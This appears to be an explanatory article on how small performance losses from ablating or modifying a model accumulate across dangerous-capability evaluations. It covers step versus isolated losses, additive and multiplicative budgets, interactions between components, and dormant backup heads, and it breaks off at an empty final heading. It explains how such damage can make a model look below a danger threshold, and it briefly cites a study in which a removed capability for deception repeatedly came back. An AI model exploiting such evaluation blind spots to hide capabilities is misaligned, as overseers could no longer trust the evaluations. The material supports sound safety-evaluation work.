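# Cumulative error across a series of dangerous-capability evaluations of a model

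## What is tested, what is changed, and which errors can build up?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. This is separate from whether the model behaves as its developers intended. Developers run these evaluations during training and before release because the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and who may use it.

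Some evaluations involve changing the model first. An evaluator might switch off part of the network to find where a hazardous skill is located, or test a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Such a change often slightly reduces the model's ordinary performance, which may be acceptable for the information gained. Over a series of tests, however, these small losses can add up, and the chance of drawing a wrong conclusion can grow. Little of the relevant research used dangerous-capability tests. Most of it comes from neighbouring subjects, including the ablation and compression of language models, the statistics of multiple testing, and drug trials, and it is often uncertain how far the findings apply to these evaluations.

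### From a score to a verdict

The raw result is usually a score on a benchmark, meaning a dataset combined with a metric that researchers take to represent some ability. This definition follows Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), whose paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that the data in tests of general ability often represent that ability badly. The concern applies at least as much to hazardous skills, because nobody can test them by letting a model help with a real attack.

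*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an outside adversary progress from access to harm. It tests the model's knowledge with four-choice questions, and separately measures how well the model resists repeated attempts to persuade it to comply and how usable its answers are once it does. Across twelve commercial models, these measures did not track one another, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted.

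A score turns into a verdict when someone compares it with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its thresholds in words: a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Automated tests only approximate that, so the company also fixes "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance on particular tests that suggest the model may have crossed the real threshold. An internal committee then reads the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. (OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

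A model that completes a hazardous task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the skill, may have been prompted badly, or may have refused. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. OpenAI was similarly cautious in its August 2026 statement about Astra, which was then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that preliminary results were too strong for OpenAI to rule out the "critical" level in cybersecurity, although it had not yet classified the model as critical. A rating can also limit a model's release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that when OpenAI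 rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in November, it released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

### Why change a model in order to test it?

A component here is any part of a model that a test can change or remove. It can be a layer (one of the stages a language model passes its input through), an attention head (a small unit within a layer that moves information between words), a set of weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or an adapter (a small add-on with its own weights). Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative one, to see what the model does without it.

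The most common reason for ablation is to find where a capability is located in a model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems by about 41 points and on general tasks by about 1. Switching off five random heads lowered the mathematics score by about 6 points, with a spread nearly as large as that drop. The skill tested was arithmetic, so the result does not establish whether knowledge of pathogens is concentrated in so few places.

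An evaluator may also want to check whether an attempt to remove a capability worked. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 capabilities from a small Llama model by editing its weights. Performance fell on every target task except spatial reasoning, where it rose slightly. The edits also had the kind of side effect that matters here. They raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, moderately for most tasks and more for some that involve generating text.

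Safeguards can also distort results, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents will score badly on a test of chemistry knowledge, whatever it knows. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate variant of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as calling for outside evaluators to get access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, among the code's ways of drawing out what a model can do. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so even an evaluator who has no interest in ablation may end up testing a modified model.

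The method of switching off a component matters too. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect the model to treat it as neutral. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of inputs, which lowers the risk of internal states that never occur in normal use, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). For the five mathematics heads, the choice made a modest difference, with a loss of about 36 points under mean ablation and 41 under zero ablation. Part of any measured loss may therefore come from the substitute value rather than from the missing component.

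### Three kinds of series

Changes can follow one another in three ways:

- **Fresh-copy series:** original → change A → test; original → change B → test; original → change C → test.
- **Lasting-change series:** original → change A → test → change B → test → change C → test.
- **Version series:** version 1 → replace one part → version 2 → replace another part → version 3, with a test at each version and perhaps a release.

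Head-by-head ablation is the standard fresh-copy series. A model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer needs *L* × *H* separate evaluations. In an early study of this kind, Michel and colleagues (2019) tested the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed little. Nothing has to carry over from one test to the next. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gate that multiplies each component's output by 1 or 0. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's effect on everything downstream without changing the learned weights, so the evaluator can restore the original model by setting the gate back to 1.

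Such a test measures an isolated loss, which is the loss caused by changing one component of an otherwise intact model. If *M*(*f*) is the score of the intact model *f*, and *f*ₕ is the same model with component *h* ablated, the isolated loss is *M*(*f*) − *M*(*f*ₕ). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this formula for groups of attention heads.

When changes stay in the model, two more quantities matter. Let *f*₀ be the original model and *f*ₖ the model after *k* changes. The step loss of change *k* is *M*(*f*ₖ₋₁) − *M*(*f*ₖ), measured against the model just before that change. The cumulative loss after *n* changes is *M*(*f*₀) − *M*(*f*ₙ), measured against the original. A tolerance is the largest loss that one test may cause, and it means little until the evaluator says which of these losses it limits.

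*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reports a small lasting-change series in which DistilGPT-2, a very small language model, went through ten cycles of having a capability for deception removed and then being forced to recover it. Perplexity on ordinary text rose in small increments from about 41.5 to 56.5 (roughly 36%), with most of the damage occurring during the recovery phases. The deceptive capability came back each time, even as the damage accumulated. DistilGPT-2 is very unlike the models that developers test for dangerous capabilities, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

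In ordinary product development, a developer produces a series of versions by fine-tuning a model, swapping an adapter, or quantizing the weights (storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory). Each change can raise or lower capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common method in which the developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model deemed safe enough to release, the developer may infer that it is acceptable too. The older model is the reference model in this comparison. Comparing version 10 with version 9 gives the step loss, but the evaluator has to compare version 10 with version 1 to get the cumulative loss.

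### Loss of performance and verdict error

"Cumulative error" can refer to loss of performance or to verdict error, which are easily confused. Loss of performance means that the model answers fewer questions correctly after it is changed. Verdict error is a wrong conclusion from a test, such as calling a capability absent when it is present, and it can occur even when the model has not been changed.

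Jin and colleagues ran into a problem of the latter sort. They used an automated judge to score the models' answers, and on a 100-point scale its scores were 23.8 points higher than human experts' on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. The judge kept the experts' ordering reasonably well, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models but not to estimate absolute risk. Differences of this size could change a verdict against a fixed threshold.

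Mistakes in carrying out an ablation can be worse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing an attention head on a simple copying task. The natural way to write the code intervenes after the model has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it does not isolate any one head. Its estimates of each head's importance had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from the corrected code, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. An evaluator who relied on the faulty version could blame the wrong components no matter how many times they repeated the test.

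Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a formula for one verdict error, failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a single scale. If the model's true level is *y*, the threshold is *y*\*, and the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* between the two, the chance that the tests find nothing above the threshold is exp(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)). If *r*(*y* − *y*\*) is 3, the chance of a miss is about 5%. Their formula does not account for damage from testing, but this is easy to add. If earlier changes have halved the model's margin over the threshold, the product falls to 1.5 and the chance of a miss rises to about 22%, more than four times as high, even though the tests are just as sensitive.

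### How damage comes to look like safety

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, lost performance can be a reason to approve a model. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets a developer regard its models as safe to deploy if they fall below a general capability threshold, score substantially lower than leading models and human experts on inexpensive tests of hazardous skills, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. The rule is sensible for models that were always weak, but a strong model that careless changes have weakened across the board would also find the first two conditions easier to meet.

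The low score may be accurate for the weakened model but misleading when applied to the original, a repaired copy or the next version, where the skill may still be intact. Some skills are also so fragile that an evaluator learns very little from their collapse. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that scores on school mathematics problems fell to 0% under nearly all removals of component groups in both models tested, while scores on a truthfulness test barely moved and in one case improved by about 4 points. Someone who saw only one of those zeros might conclude that the missing group held the mathematical skill. Evaluators usually guard against this mistake by tracking the model's score on ordinary tasks alongside its dangerous-capability score, but it is still hard to distinguish the removal of a skill from general damage.

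### A running example

The arithmetic from here on uses a made-up example. A test consists of four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The original model scores 80%, and an evaluator makes ten changes to it. A score of 60% or more counts as a sign that the capability is present, and each change has a tolerance of two points. All ten changes can then stay within tolerance while the final score falls close to 60%. The exact score depends on whether the losses add or multiply.

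Raw scores understate lost knowledge because they include correct guesses. If the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a score of 80% means that it knows about 73% of the answers, and a score of 60% means that it knows about 47%. A fall from 80% to 60% therefore cuts the raw score by a quarter but the model's knowledge by more than a third. Once the score falls to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the test can't detect further damage. With 400 questions, a score of 80% also has a standard error of two points, which is as large as the tolerance, so a single apparent loss of that size might be due to luck.

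### Is there a published budget?

A cumulative budget would limit the total loss over such a series, or the total chance of a wrong verdict. As of early December 2026, no developer or public body seems to have published one for dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers describe checks on one model or one stage at a time. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it evaluates models and safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. It also applies "safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is closer to a budget, but a margin on a single decision does not limit what accumulates over a series of decisions.

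European practice relies on comparison. According to Future of Life Institute, the duty to bring in outside evaluators does not apply to a model already proven comparably safe, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions lighter publication duties for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A footnote in the *Preparedness Framework* may be the closest thing to a rule for a series of versions. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross the High threshold, models it distills (trains to imitate the first), fine-tunes or quantizes from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Ten such steps could together increase capability significantly even if each increase was too small to count as significant, and the footnote has no provision for adding them up.

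## Do the allowed losses add or multiply?

An evaluator can limit the total damage from a series of changes with either an additive or a multiplicative budget. An additive budget limits the sum of the losses, so if ten changes may each lower the score by two points, together they may lower it by twenty. A multiplicative budget sets a minimum for the product of the fractions of performance kept at each step, so if ten changes must each keep 98% of the current score, together they must keep about 82% of the original. The two totals are close when losses are small but diverge as losses grow. Both methods are exact if the evaluator uses step losses, which compare each changed model with the one just before it.

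### Why step losses sum to the cumulative loss

Let *M*(*f*ₖ) again be the score after *k* changes, so that the step loss of change *k* is *d*ₖ = *M*(*f*ₖ₋₁) − *M*(*f*ₖ). The sum of the first three step losses is

[*M*(*f*₀) − *M*(*f*₁)] + [*M*(*f*₁) − *M*(*f*₂)] + [*M*(*f*₂) − *M*(*f*₃)] = *M*(*f*₀) − *M*(*f*₃).

The step losses form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate scores cancel for any number of changes. If a model's score goes from 80% to 78%, then up to 79% and down to 75%, the step losses are 2, −1 and 4 points, which sum to the cumulative loss of 5 points.

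The step losses add up to the total loss however strongly the changes depend on one another, but the way that total divides among the components can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two components back each other up, so that removing either one lowers the score from 80% to 79%, but removing both lowers it to 70%. The step losses are 1 and then 9 points, which add up to the correct total of 10. Reversing the order gives the same total, but the 9-point loss falls on the other component.

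Isolated losses aren't guaranteed to add up to the loss that the same changes cause together, and in practice they often don't. Each is measured from the original model, so there are no intermediate scores to cancel. A fresh-copy series doesn't need a budget for cumulative loss, because the evaluator returns to the intact model after every test.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to a model's internal state. It studies edits that change individual facts by adjusting the model's weights. After a series of edits, the total change in a hidden representation (the list of numbers that a layer passes on) is exactly the sum of the changes made by each edit. The paper also derives a law under which distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits, but the law further assumes that the edits all push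 in the same direction and that the main directions along which the representations vary stay fixed. The paper's measurements show the second assumption breaking down as edits accumulate. The telescoping identity alone gives no growth rate, since it holds for any sequence of scores.

Losses can be added only if they all come from the same test, so a budget has to specify which score it limits. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a single round of pruning that set half of a model's weights to zero lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. If an evaluator measured one step in English and the next in Swahili, the sum of the two losses would not describe the model's loss on either test.

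Measuring each version once, and using that score as both the end of one step and the start of the next, also reduces the error in the total loss. The intermediate scores cancel when the losses are added, and so do their sampling errors. In the running example, with 400 questions per test and a fall from 80% to 60%, the total loss has a standard error of about 3 points. If the evaluator instead measured ten before-and-after pairs on twenty separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error would be about 10 points, half the 20-point loss.

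### Multiplying the fractions kept

For the multiplicative version, let *r*ₖ be the step loss as a share of the score just before the change, *r*ₖ = *d*ₖ / *M*(*f*ₖ₋₁). The fraction kept at that step is 1 − *r*ₖ = *M*(*f*ₖ) / *M*(*f*ₖ₋₁). When the evaluator multiplies these fractions, the intermediate scores cancel again:

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) ⋯ (1 − *r*ₙ) = *M*(*f*ₙ) / *M*(*f*₀).

The model that went from 80% to 78%, then 79%, then 75% kept 78/80 × 79/78 × 75/79 = 75/80, or 93.75%, of its original score.

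Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [*M*(*f*ₙ) / *M*(*f*₀)] = ln(1 − *r*₁) + ln(1 − *r*₂) + ⋯ + ln(1 − *r*ₙ).

A multiplicative budget is an additive budget on a logarithmic scale. A total allowance of 10% is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on this scale, and each step that loses 2% of the current score uses about 0.020. The allowance therefore covers five such steps but not six.

If each allowed loss is a percentage of the original score, the evaluator can add the losses to get the exact total. If each is a percentage of the score just before the change, the evaluator has to multiply the fractions of the score that remain after each change, because the same 2% is fewer points each time.

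### How far apart the two totals can get

Suppose that someone adds the percentages anyway. As long as every *r*ₖ lies between 0 and 1, the fraction of performance actually kept stays within two limits:

1 − Σ*r*ₖ ≤ Π(1 − *r*ₖ) ≤ exp(−Σ*r*ₖ).

Σ is the sum over all the steps and Π is the product. For two losses *a* and *b*, the product (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) equals 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab*. The last term can't be negative, so the product is at least 1 − *a* − *b*. Repeating the argument one loss at a time gives the left-hand limit for any number of steps. The right-hand limit holds because 1 − *r* is at most exp(−*r*).

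Adding the percentages therefore never understates the total loss if no step raises the score. The last column below gives 1 − exp(−Σ*r*ₖ), the smallest possible total loss for a given sum.

| Series of changes | Additive total | Multiplicative total | Smallest possible for that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses of 2% | 20% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| Ten losses of 10% | 100% | 65.1% | 63.2% |
| Fifty losses of 2% | 100% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

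The gap comes from terms like *ab*. Under the multiplicative rule, a second loss applies only to what remains after the first, whereas addition applies it to the full original amount. Ten losses of 2% form 45 pairs, each of which contributes 0.04 percentage points of overlap. That makes 1.8 points, slightly more than the actual gap of 1.7, because overlaps among three or more losses reduce the total. With ten losses of 10%, each pair contributes a full percentage point, so the two rules give very different results.

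For small totals, the gap is about half the square of the summed loss, which is half a percentage point for a sum of 10% and two points for a sum of 20%. The remaining score depends mainly on the sum, and much less on the size of each loss. Fifty losses of 2% each look harmless, but together they leave the model with barely more than a third of its original score, much as ten losses of 10% do.

The left-hand limit can fail when scores rise as well as fall, as they do across a series of model versions. If one version gains 50% and the next loses 50%, the percentages sum to zero, but the final score is only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original. Step losses measured in points don't have this problem.

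### A percentage of what?

Both rules depend on the scale used for the scores. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can choose from at least two scales, the raw score and the part of the score above chance. The usual correction for chance, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) applies to its tasks, is (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *a* is the accuracy and *b* the chance level. It sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1. In the running example, *b* is 25%, so raw scores of 80% and 60% become 73% and 47%, as before.

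The table below follows the example through ten changes under three readings of "a tolerance of two".

| Loss at each change | Cost of the first change | Score after ten changes | First change to bring the score below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.0 points | 60.0% | 11th |
| 2% of the current score | 1.6 points | 65.4% | 15th |
| 2% of the current score above chance | 1.1 points | 69.9% | 23rd |

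Writing "2% per test" into a protocol without specifying which of the three tolerances is meant leaves almost ten points of the final score undetermined. Part of this spread arises because the tolerances differ in size from the start. The rest comes from compounding, since the proportional losses shrink as the score falls and the losses in points do not. The fixed loss of two points would push the score below chance at the 28th change, even though a model can always score around chance by guessing. Losses proportional to the score above chance can never push it below chance.

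Raw ratios also understate the damage to a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) concerns model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait that researchers want to study. To check that this training has not damaged general ability, the paper divides the new model's accuracy by the base model's and caps the result at 1, without correcting for chance. On the test in the running example, a model that had lost all its knowledge and guessed every answer would still appear to keep 31% of its performance. The cap is harmless in a single comparison with the base model, but it would distort a product of step ratios. If a score rose from 80% to 84% and then returned to 80%, the product of the capped ratios would show a loss of about 5% when there was no overall loss.

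*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* defines the chance level as the accuracy of the best constant answer, which can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If option C were correct for 31% of the questions in the running example, a model that had learned only to answer C would score 31%. Where questions have different numbers of options, *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects each question for chance separately and then averages the results. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score under this scheme. An additive budget still works with negative scores, but the fraction kept is then meaningless and its logarithm is undefined.

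The correction can change which skill appears to have suffered more. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. Nine shrank, vanished or reversed once the scores were corrected for chance or compared within one answer format. For example, Du and colleagues had reported that Mistral-7B, when given longer inputs, lost 34.2 points on school mathematics problems and 20.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After the correction, the model had lost 48% of its mathematics score and 70% of its MMLU score.

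### Does real damage follow either rule?

Wang and Bagci also provide some evidence that it is natural to measure loss as a proportion of the score above chance. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including random noise, layer removal, pruning and quantization, and tested each model on 16 tasks as the damage increased. The score above chance, as a fraction of the intact model's, roughly followed exp(−*n* × *h*), where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task, so the loss on a logarithmic scale is roughly *n* × *h*. The formula accounted for 87% to 95% of the variation under noise, zeroed weights and ablated neurons, and for 70% to 93% under pruning and quantization.

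This supports a multiplicative budget less strongly than it may seem to. Wang and Bagci increased one kind of damage at a time, starting from the intact model, and estimated its strength separately at each level. They did not apply different changes one after another, so their results don't show whether the strengths of successive changes add up. The findings also concern short answers to ordinary questions. Longer tasks such as writing code followed different patterns, and none of the tasks measured a dangerous capability.

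Even so, the formula implies that watching only one score can understate the loss on other tests. If one test is twice as fragile as another, the fraction it keeps is the square of the other's. Wang and Bagci measured fragility relative to choosing among options and found a median of 1.5 for writing out the bare answer and 2.5 for writing it in JSON, a structured data format. If ten changes each take 2% of the above-chance score on a multiple-choice test, the total loss is 18%. At those ratios, the same changes would take 26% when the model has to write the answer and about 40% when it has to write it in JSON. Predictions of the accuracy left after compression were typically off by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they assumed that every task loses the same fraction. Using each task's own fragility roughly halved that error.

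*Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (Panferov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) also reports a multiplicative rule, though for a different quantity. They trained small models with compressed weights and measured each model's "capacity". A compressed model with a capacity of 0.8 does as well as an uncompressed one with 80% as many parameters. When they combined two kinds of compression, the joint capacity was close to the product of the separate ones, with errors of around 0.01 except at 2-bit weights. Two methods with capacities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give about 0.72. But these models learned under compression from the start, whereas an evaluator changes a finished model, and multiplying capacities is not the same as multiplying test scores.

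The additive rule has been less reliable as a forecast. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck*, subtracted the separate losses from quantization and from low-rank decomposition (which replaces a large table of weights with smaller ones) to predict the accuracy of a model compressed in both ways. The measured accuracy was usually lower than predicted. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, similarly found up to 13% additional error in perplexity when they combined pruning with quantization. Neither result contradicts the telescoping identity, because these forecasts used losses measured with each method applied alone.

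### Budgets that software and benchmarks already use

Ordinary model compression uses both absolute and relative limits on lost accuracy. OpenVINO's *Quantizing with Accuracy Control* describes a quantization tool that lets the user set a maximum drop in accuracy, 0.01 by default, and choose whether the drop is absolute (the default) or relative. For a model that scores 80%, a limit of 0.01 allows a fall to 79% if it is absolute and to 79.2% if it is relative. According to OpenVINO's *[Deprecated] AccuracyAwareQuantization Parameters*, an older tool measures both kinds of drop from the full-precision model, so the limit covers the combined effect of quantizing all the layers.

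MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks of computing speed, uses a proportional limit. Entries in the "closed division" for the model Llama 3.1 405B must reach 99% of the accuracy of a 16-bit reference version. A company that uses several techniques to speed up the model must keep their combined accuracy loss within that 1%.

These limits cap the cumulative loss only because the reference stays fixed. If a developer ran a 1% check ten times and used each output as the next reference, a model that began at 80% could pass every check and still fall to 70% under the absolute rule or 72.4% under the relative one.

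### Splitting a total over ten tests

Suppose that the evaluator will accept a total loss of 10% over ten tests and wants to give each test the same tolerance. Under an additive budget, each test may cost 1% of the original score. Under a multiplicative budget with total *R* and *n* tests, each may cost

*r* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*)

of the current score. For *R* = 10% and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^0.1, or 1.048%. An evaluator who allowed 1% of the current score at each step would end with a total loss of 9.6%, slightly inside the budget.

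The difference between 1% and 1.048% is too small to matter. On a raw score of 80%, it is about 0.04 points, or one question in 2,600. When the total is this small, the evaluator may as well use the simpler figure, which is also the more cautious one, and give more thought to the choice of scale.

The same formula can be used to convert a verdict threshold into a tolerance. In the running example, the score must stay at 60% or above after ten changes. The evaluator can meet that threshold by allowing each test a loss of 2 points, 2.84% of the current score, or 4.42% of the current margin above chance. All three allow the score to fall to 60%, but they spread the loss differently. The additive tolerance allows a loss of 2 points every time, while the tolerance on the margin above chance allows 2.4 points at the first change and 1.6 at the last.

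### Which rule to use

An additive budget in points fits best when the verdict depends on a fixed threshold, because the model's margin over the threshold is also in points. If the margin is 20 points, each point lost uses up a twentieth of it, whether the loss comes at the first change or the tenth. A model that starts at 64% has only 4 points of margin over a 60% threshold. Split equally across ten changes, that allows a loss of 0.4 points per change, or fewer than two questions out of 400, and the evaluator would need a much longer test to enforce so small a limit.

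A multiplicative budget makes more sense when each change tends to remove a share of the remaining performance, or when the evaluator wants one limit for tests with very different starting scores. A five-point loss matters much more when the starting score is 30% than when it is 80%. A multiplicative budget also suits the general score, which usually combines several ordinary tasks and has no threshold. The general score is also the one to limit when a change is meant to remove a dangerous capability, because the dangerous-capability score is then supposed to fall.

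Neither adding nor multiplying the allowed losses predicts how a model will behave. A two-point tolerance is only the loss an evaluator will accept, and the next change may lower the score by nothing or by thirty points, especially if later layers amplify the damage. Ren and colleagues tested how well a model kept its reasoning ability after a series of edits made with a method called ROME. After ten edits, average accuracy had fallen by only 2.74 points. At that rate, a hundred edits would have lowered it by about 27 points if the losses added, and somewhat less if they multiplied. In fact, accuracy after a hundred edits was close to zero.

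## Why do losses measured one component at a time not add up?

Suppose the model in the running example has two components, A and B, either of which can supply the hazardous knowledge by itself. The intact model scores 80%. Switching off either one alone leaves the score at 80% because the other still supplies the knowledge. Switching off both lowers the score to 25%, the level of guessing. The two losses measured separately add up to zero, but the joint loss is 55 points.

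A stricter tolerance doesn't help, since both components would pass even a tolerance of zero. The isolated losses are compatible with any joint loss up to 55 points, the model's full margin above chance, and the evaluator already knew that limit before running any tests. Testing pairs isn't enough either. If three components can each supply the knowledge, removing any one or two of them doesn't lower the score, and the loss appears only when all three are removed. Any useful limit on the joint loss requires an assumption about how the components affect one another.

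The sum can also be too high. If the model needs both A and B to answer, removing either one lowers the score by 55 points, and removing both lowers it by the same 55. The separate losses then add up to 110 points, more than the model's entire score.

Evaluators measure losses in isolation because this takes only one test per component, but a long list of small losses is easy to misread as a list of parts that the model can do without all at once. For example, Michel and colleagues found that most of BERT's 144 heads contribute little individually, which does not by itself mean that the model could lose most of them together.

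### Splitting a joint loss into interactions

Let *L*(*M*) be the loss when the evaluator removes a whole set of components *M* from the intact model. The interaction of A and B is the part of their joint loss that the isolated losses do not account for:

*I*(AB) = *L*(AB) − *L*(A) − *L*(B).

With invented scores, the main cases look like this:

| How A and B are related | *L*(A) | *L*(B) | *I*(AB) | *L*(AB) |
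|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | +55 | 55 |
| Each partly covers for the other | 1 | 1 | +8 | 10 |
| They do unrelated work | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| The model needs both | 55 | 55 | −55 | 55 |

For three components, the interaction is whatever remains after the isolated losses and the pairwise interactions:

*I*(ABC) = *L*(ABC) − *L*(AB) − *L*(AC) − *L*(BC) + *L*(A) + *L*(B) + *L*(C).

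If any one of the three is enough, every term on the right is zero except the first, so the triple interaction is the full 55 points. The general formula for a set *T* is

*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*S*|) *L*(*S*),

where the sum runs over all subsets *S* of *T*, |*T*| is the number of components in *T*, and removing nothing costs nothing. Adding up the interactions of every non-empty subset of *M*, with each isolated loss counted as the interaction of a single component, gives back *L*(*M*) exactly. This is an instance of Möbius inversion, a standard result in combinatorics, and it assumes nothing about how the model works.

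A joint loss from ten components has 1,023 terms, one for each combination of one or more components. Ten are isolated losses, 45 are pairwise interactions, and 968 involve three or more components. Measuring every term is impractical for a real network, since 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, before counting larger groups.

Step losses do add up to the total loss. If A has already been removed, the step loss of B is *L*(AB) − *L*(A), which equals *L*(B) + *I*(AB). In general, a component's step loss is its isolated loss plus every interaction that links it to the components already removed, so the order of removal affects how the total divides among the components.

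### Eleven attention heads in GPT-2-small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between joint and summed losses in a real network. It used GPT-2-small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on a name-completion task unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the margin by which the model's logit (its raw output score) for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John". This margin averages 2.57 in the intact model.

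In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to three primary heads that copy the correct name to the output, and identified eight backup heads that can take over from them. Gong and colleagues later removed each head alone and then the groups.

| Heads removed | Sum of isolated losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

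Based on the sum of the isolated losses, the model should keep 74% of its margin after losing all eleven heads, but it kept only 49%. Within each group, the sum of the isolated losses is close to the joint loss or slightly above it. The discrepancy comes from interactions between the two groups, which amount to 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint loss.

Gong and colleagues describe the losses as approximately additive for a random set of the same number of heads, though they give no figures. Adding the losses may therefore be a fair approximation for components that do unrelated work. But someone looking for a particular capability will tend to pick components that do the same work, and for those the sum was wrong by a factor of almost two.

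### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to find by measuring components one at a time in the intact model. The proof constructs a small example in which the strength of the correct answer is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

Here *q* is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, and *b* is the activity of a backup, normally 1. Another component, *n*, also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, the answer has strength 1 whatever *b* is, so switching off the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. The same is true of *n*, so the two components produce identical measurements. Once the primary heads are removed, the strength equals *b*. Switching off the backup then reduces the answer's strength from 1 to 0, while switching off *n* still has no effect.

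An evaluator can distinguish them by measuring each candidate's effect with and without the primary heads present and seeing how much it grows when they are removed. This growth combines all the interactions between the candidate and the removed heads, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues judged the method by the chance that it ranks a known backup above another head picked at random, where guessing would score 50%. Ranking by growth scored 94%, compared with 60% for ranking by isolated loss and 67% for the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model.

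The method requires the evaluator to already know which primary heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed sets of three wrong heads that did similar damage, the ranking of the backups fell to about 40%, worse than chance. Even with the right heads removed, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-ranked candidates.

The proof covers only measurements recorded for one component at a time, namely its activity, its isolated loss and the output's sensitivity to it. Comparing components in an intact model can reveal more. The activity of the known backups tended to rise and fall with that of the primary heads more than other heads' activity did, and ranking heads by this correlation reached 93% without removing any of them. However, only three of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups.

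Evidence from other models is less direct, because the tests did not compare a joint loss with a sum of isolated losses. Gong and colleagues studied eight models from six families, up to Llama-3.1-8B, on a task of continuing repeated random sequences. In each model, they removed four primary heads along with ten that their method had selected, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. Removing the selected heads did more damage in all eight models, by a factor of 6.7 on average across families, but another selection method that uses only the intact model averaged 6.9. The factor of almost two therefore comes from one small model on one task.

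### Repair, or the release of a counterweight?

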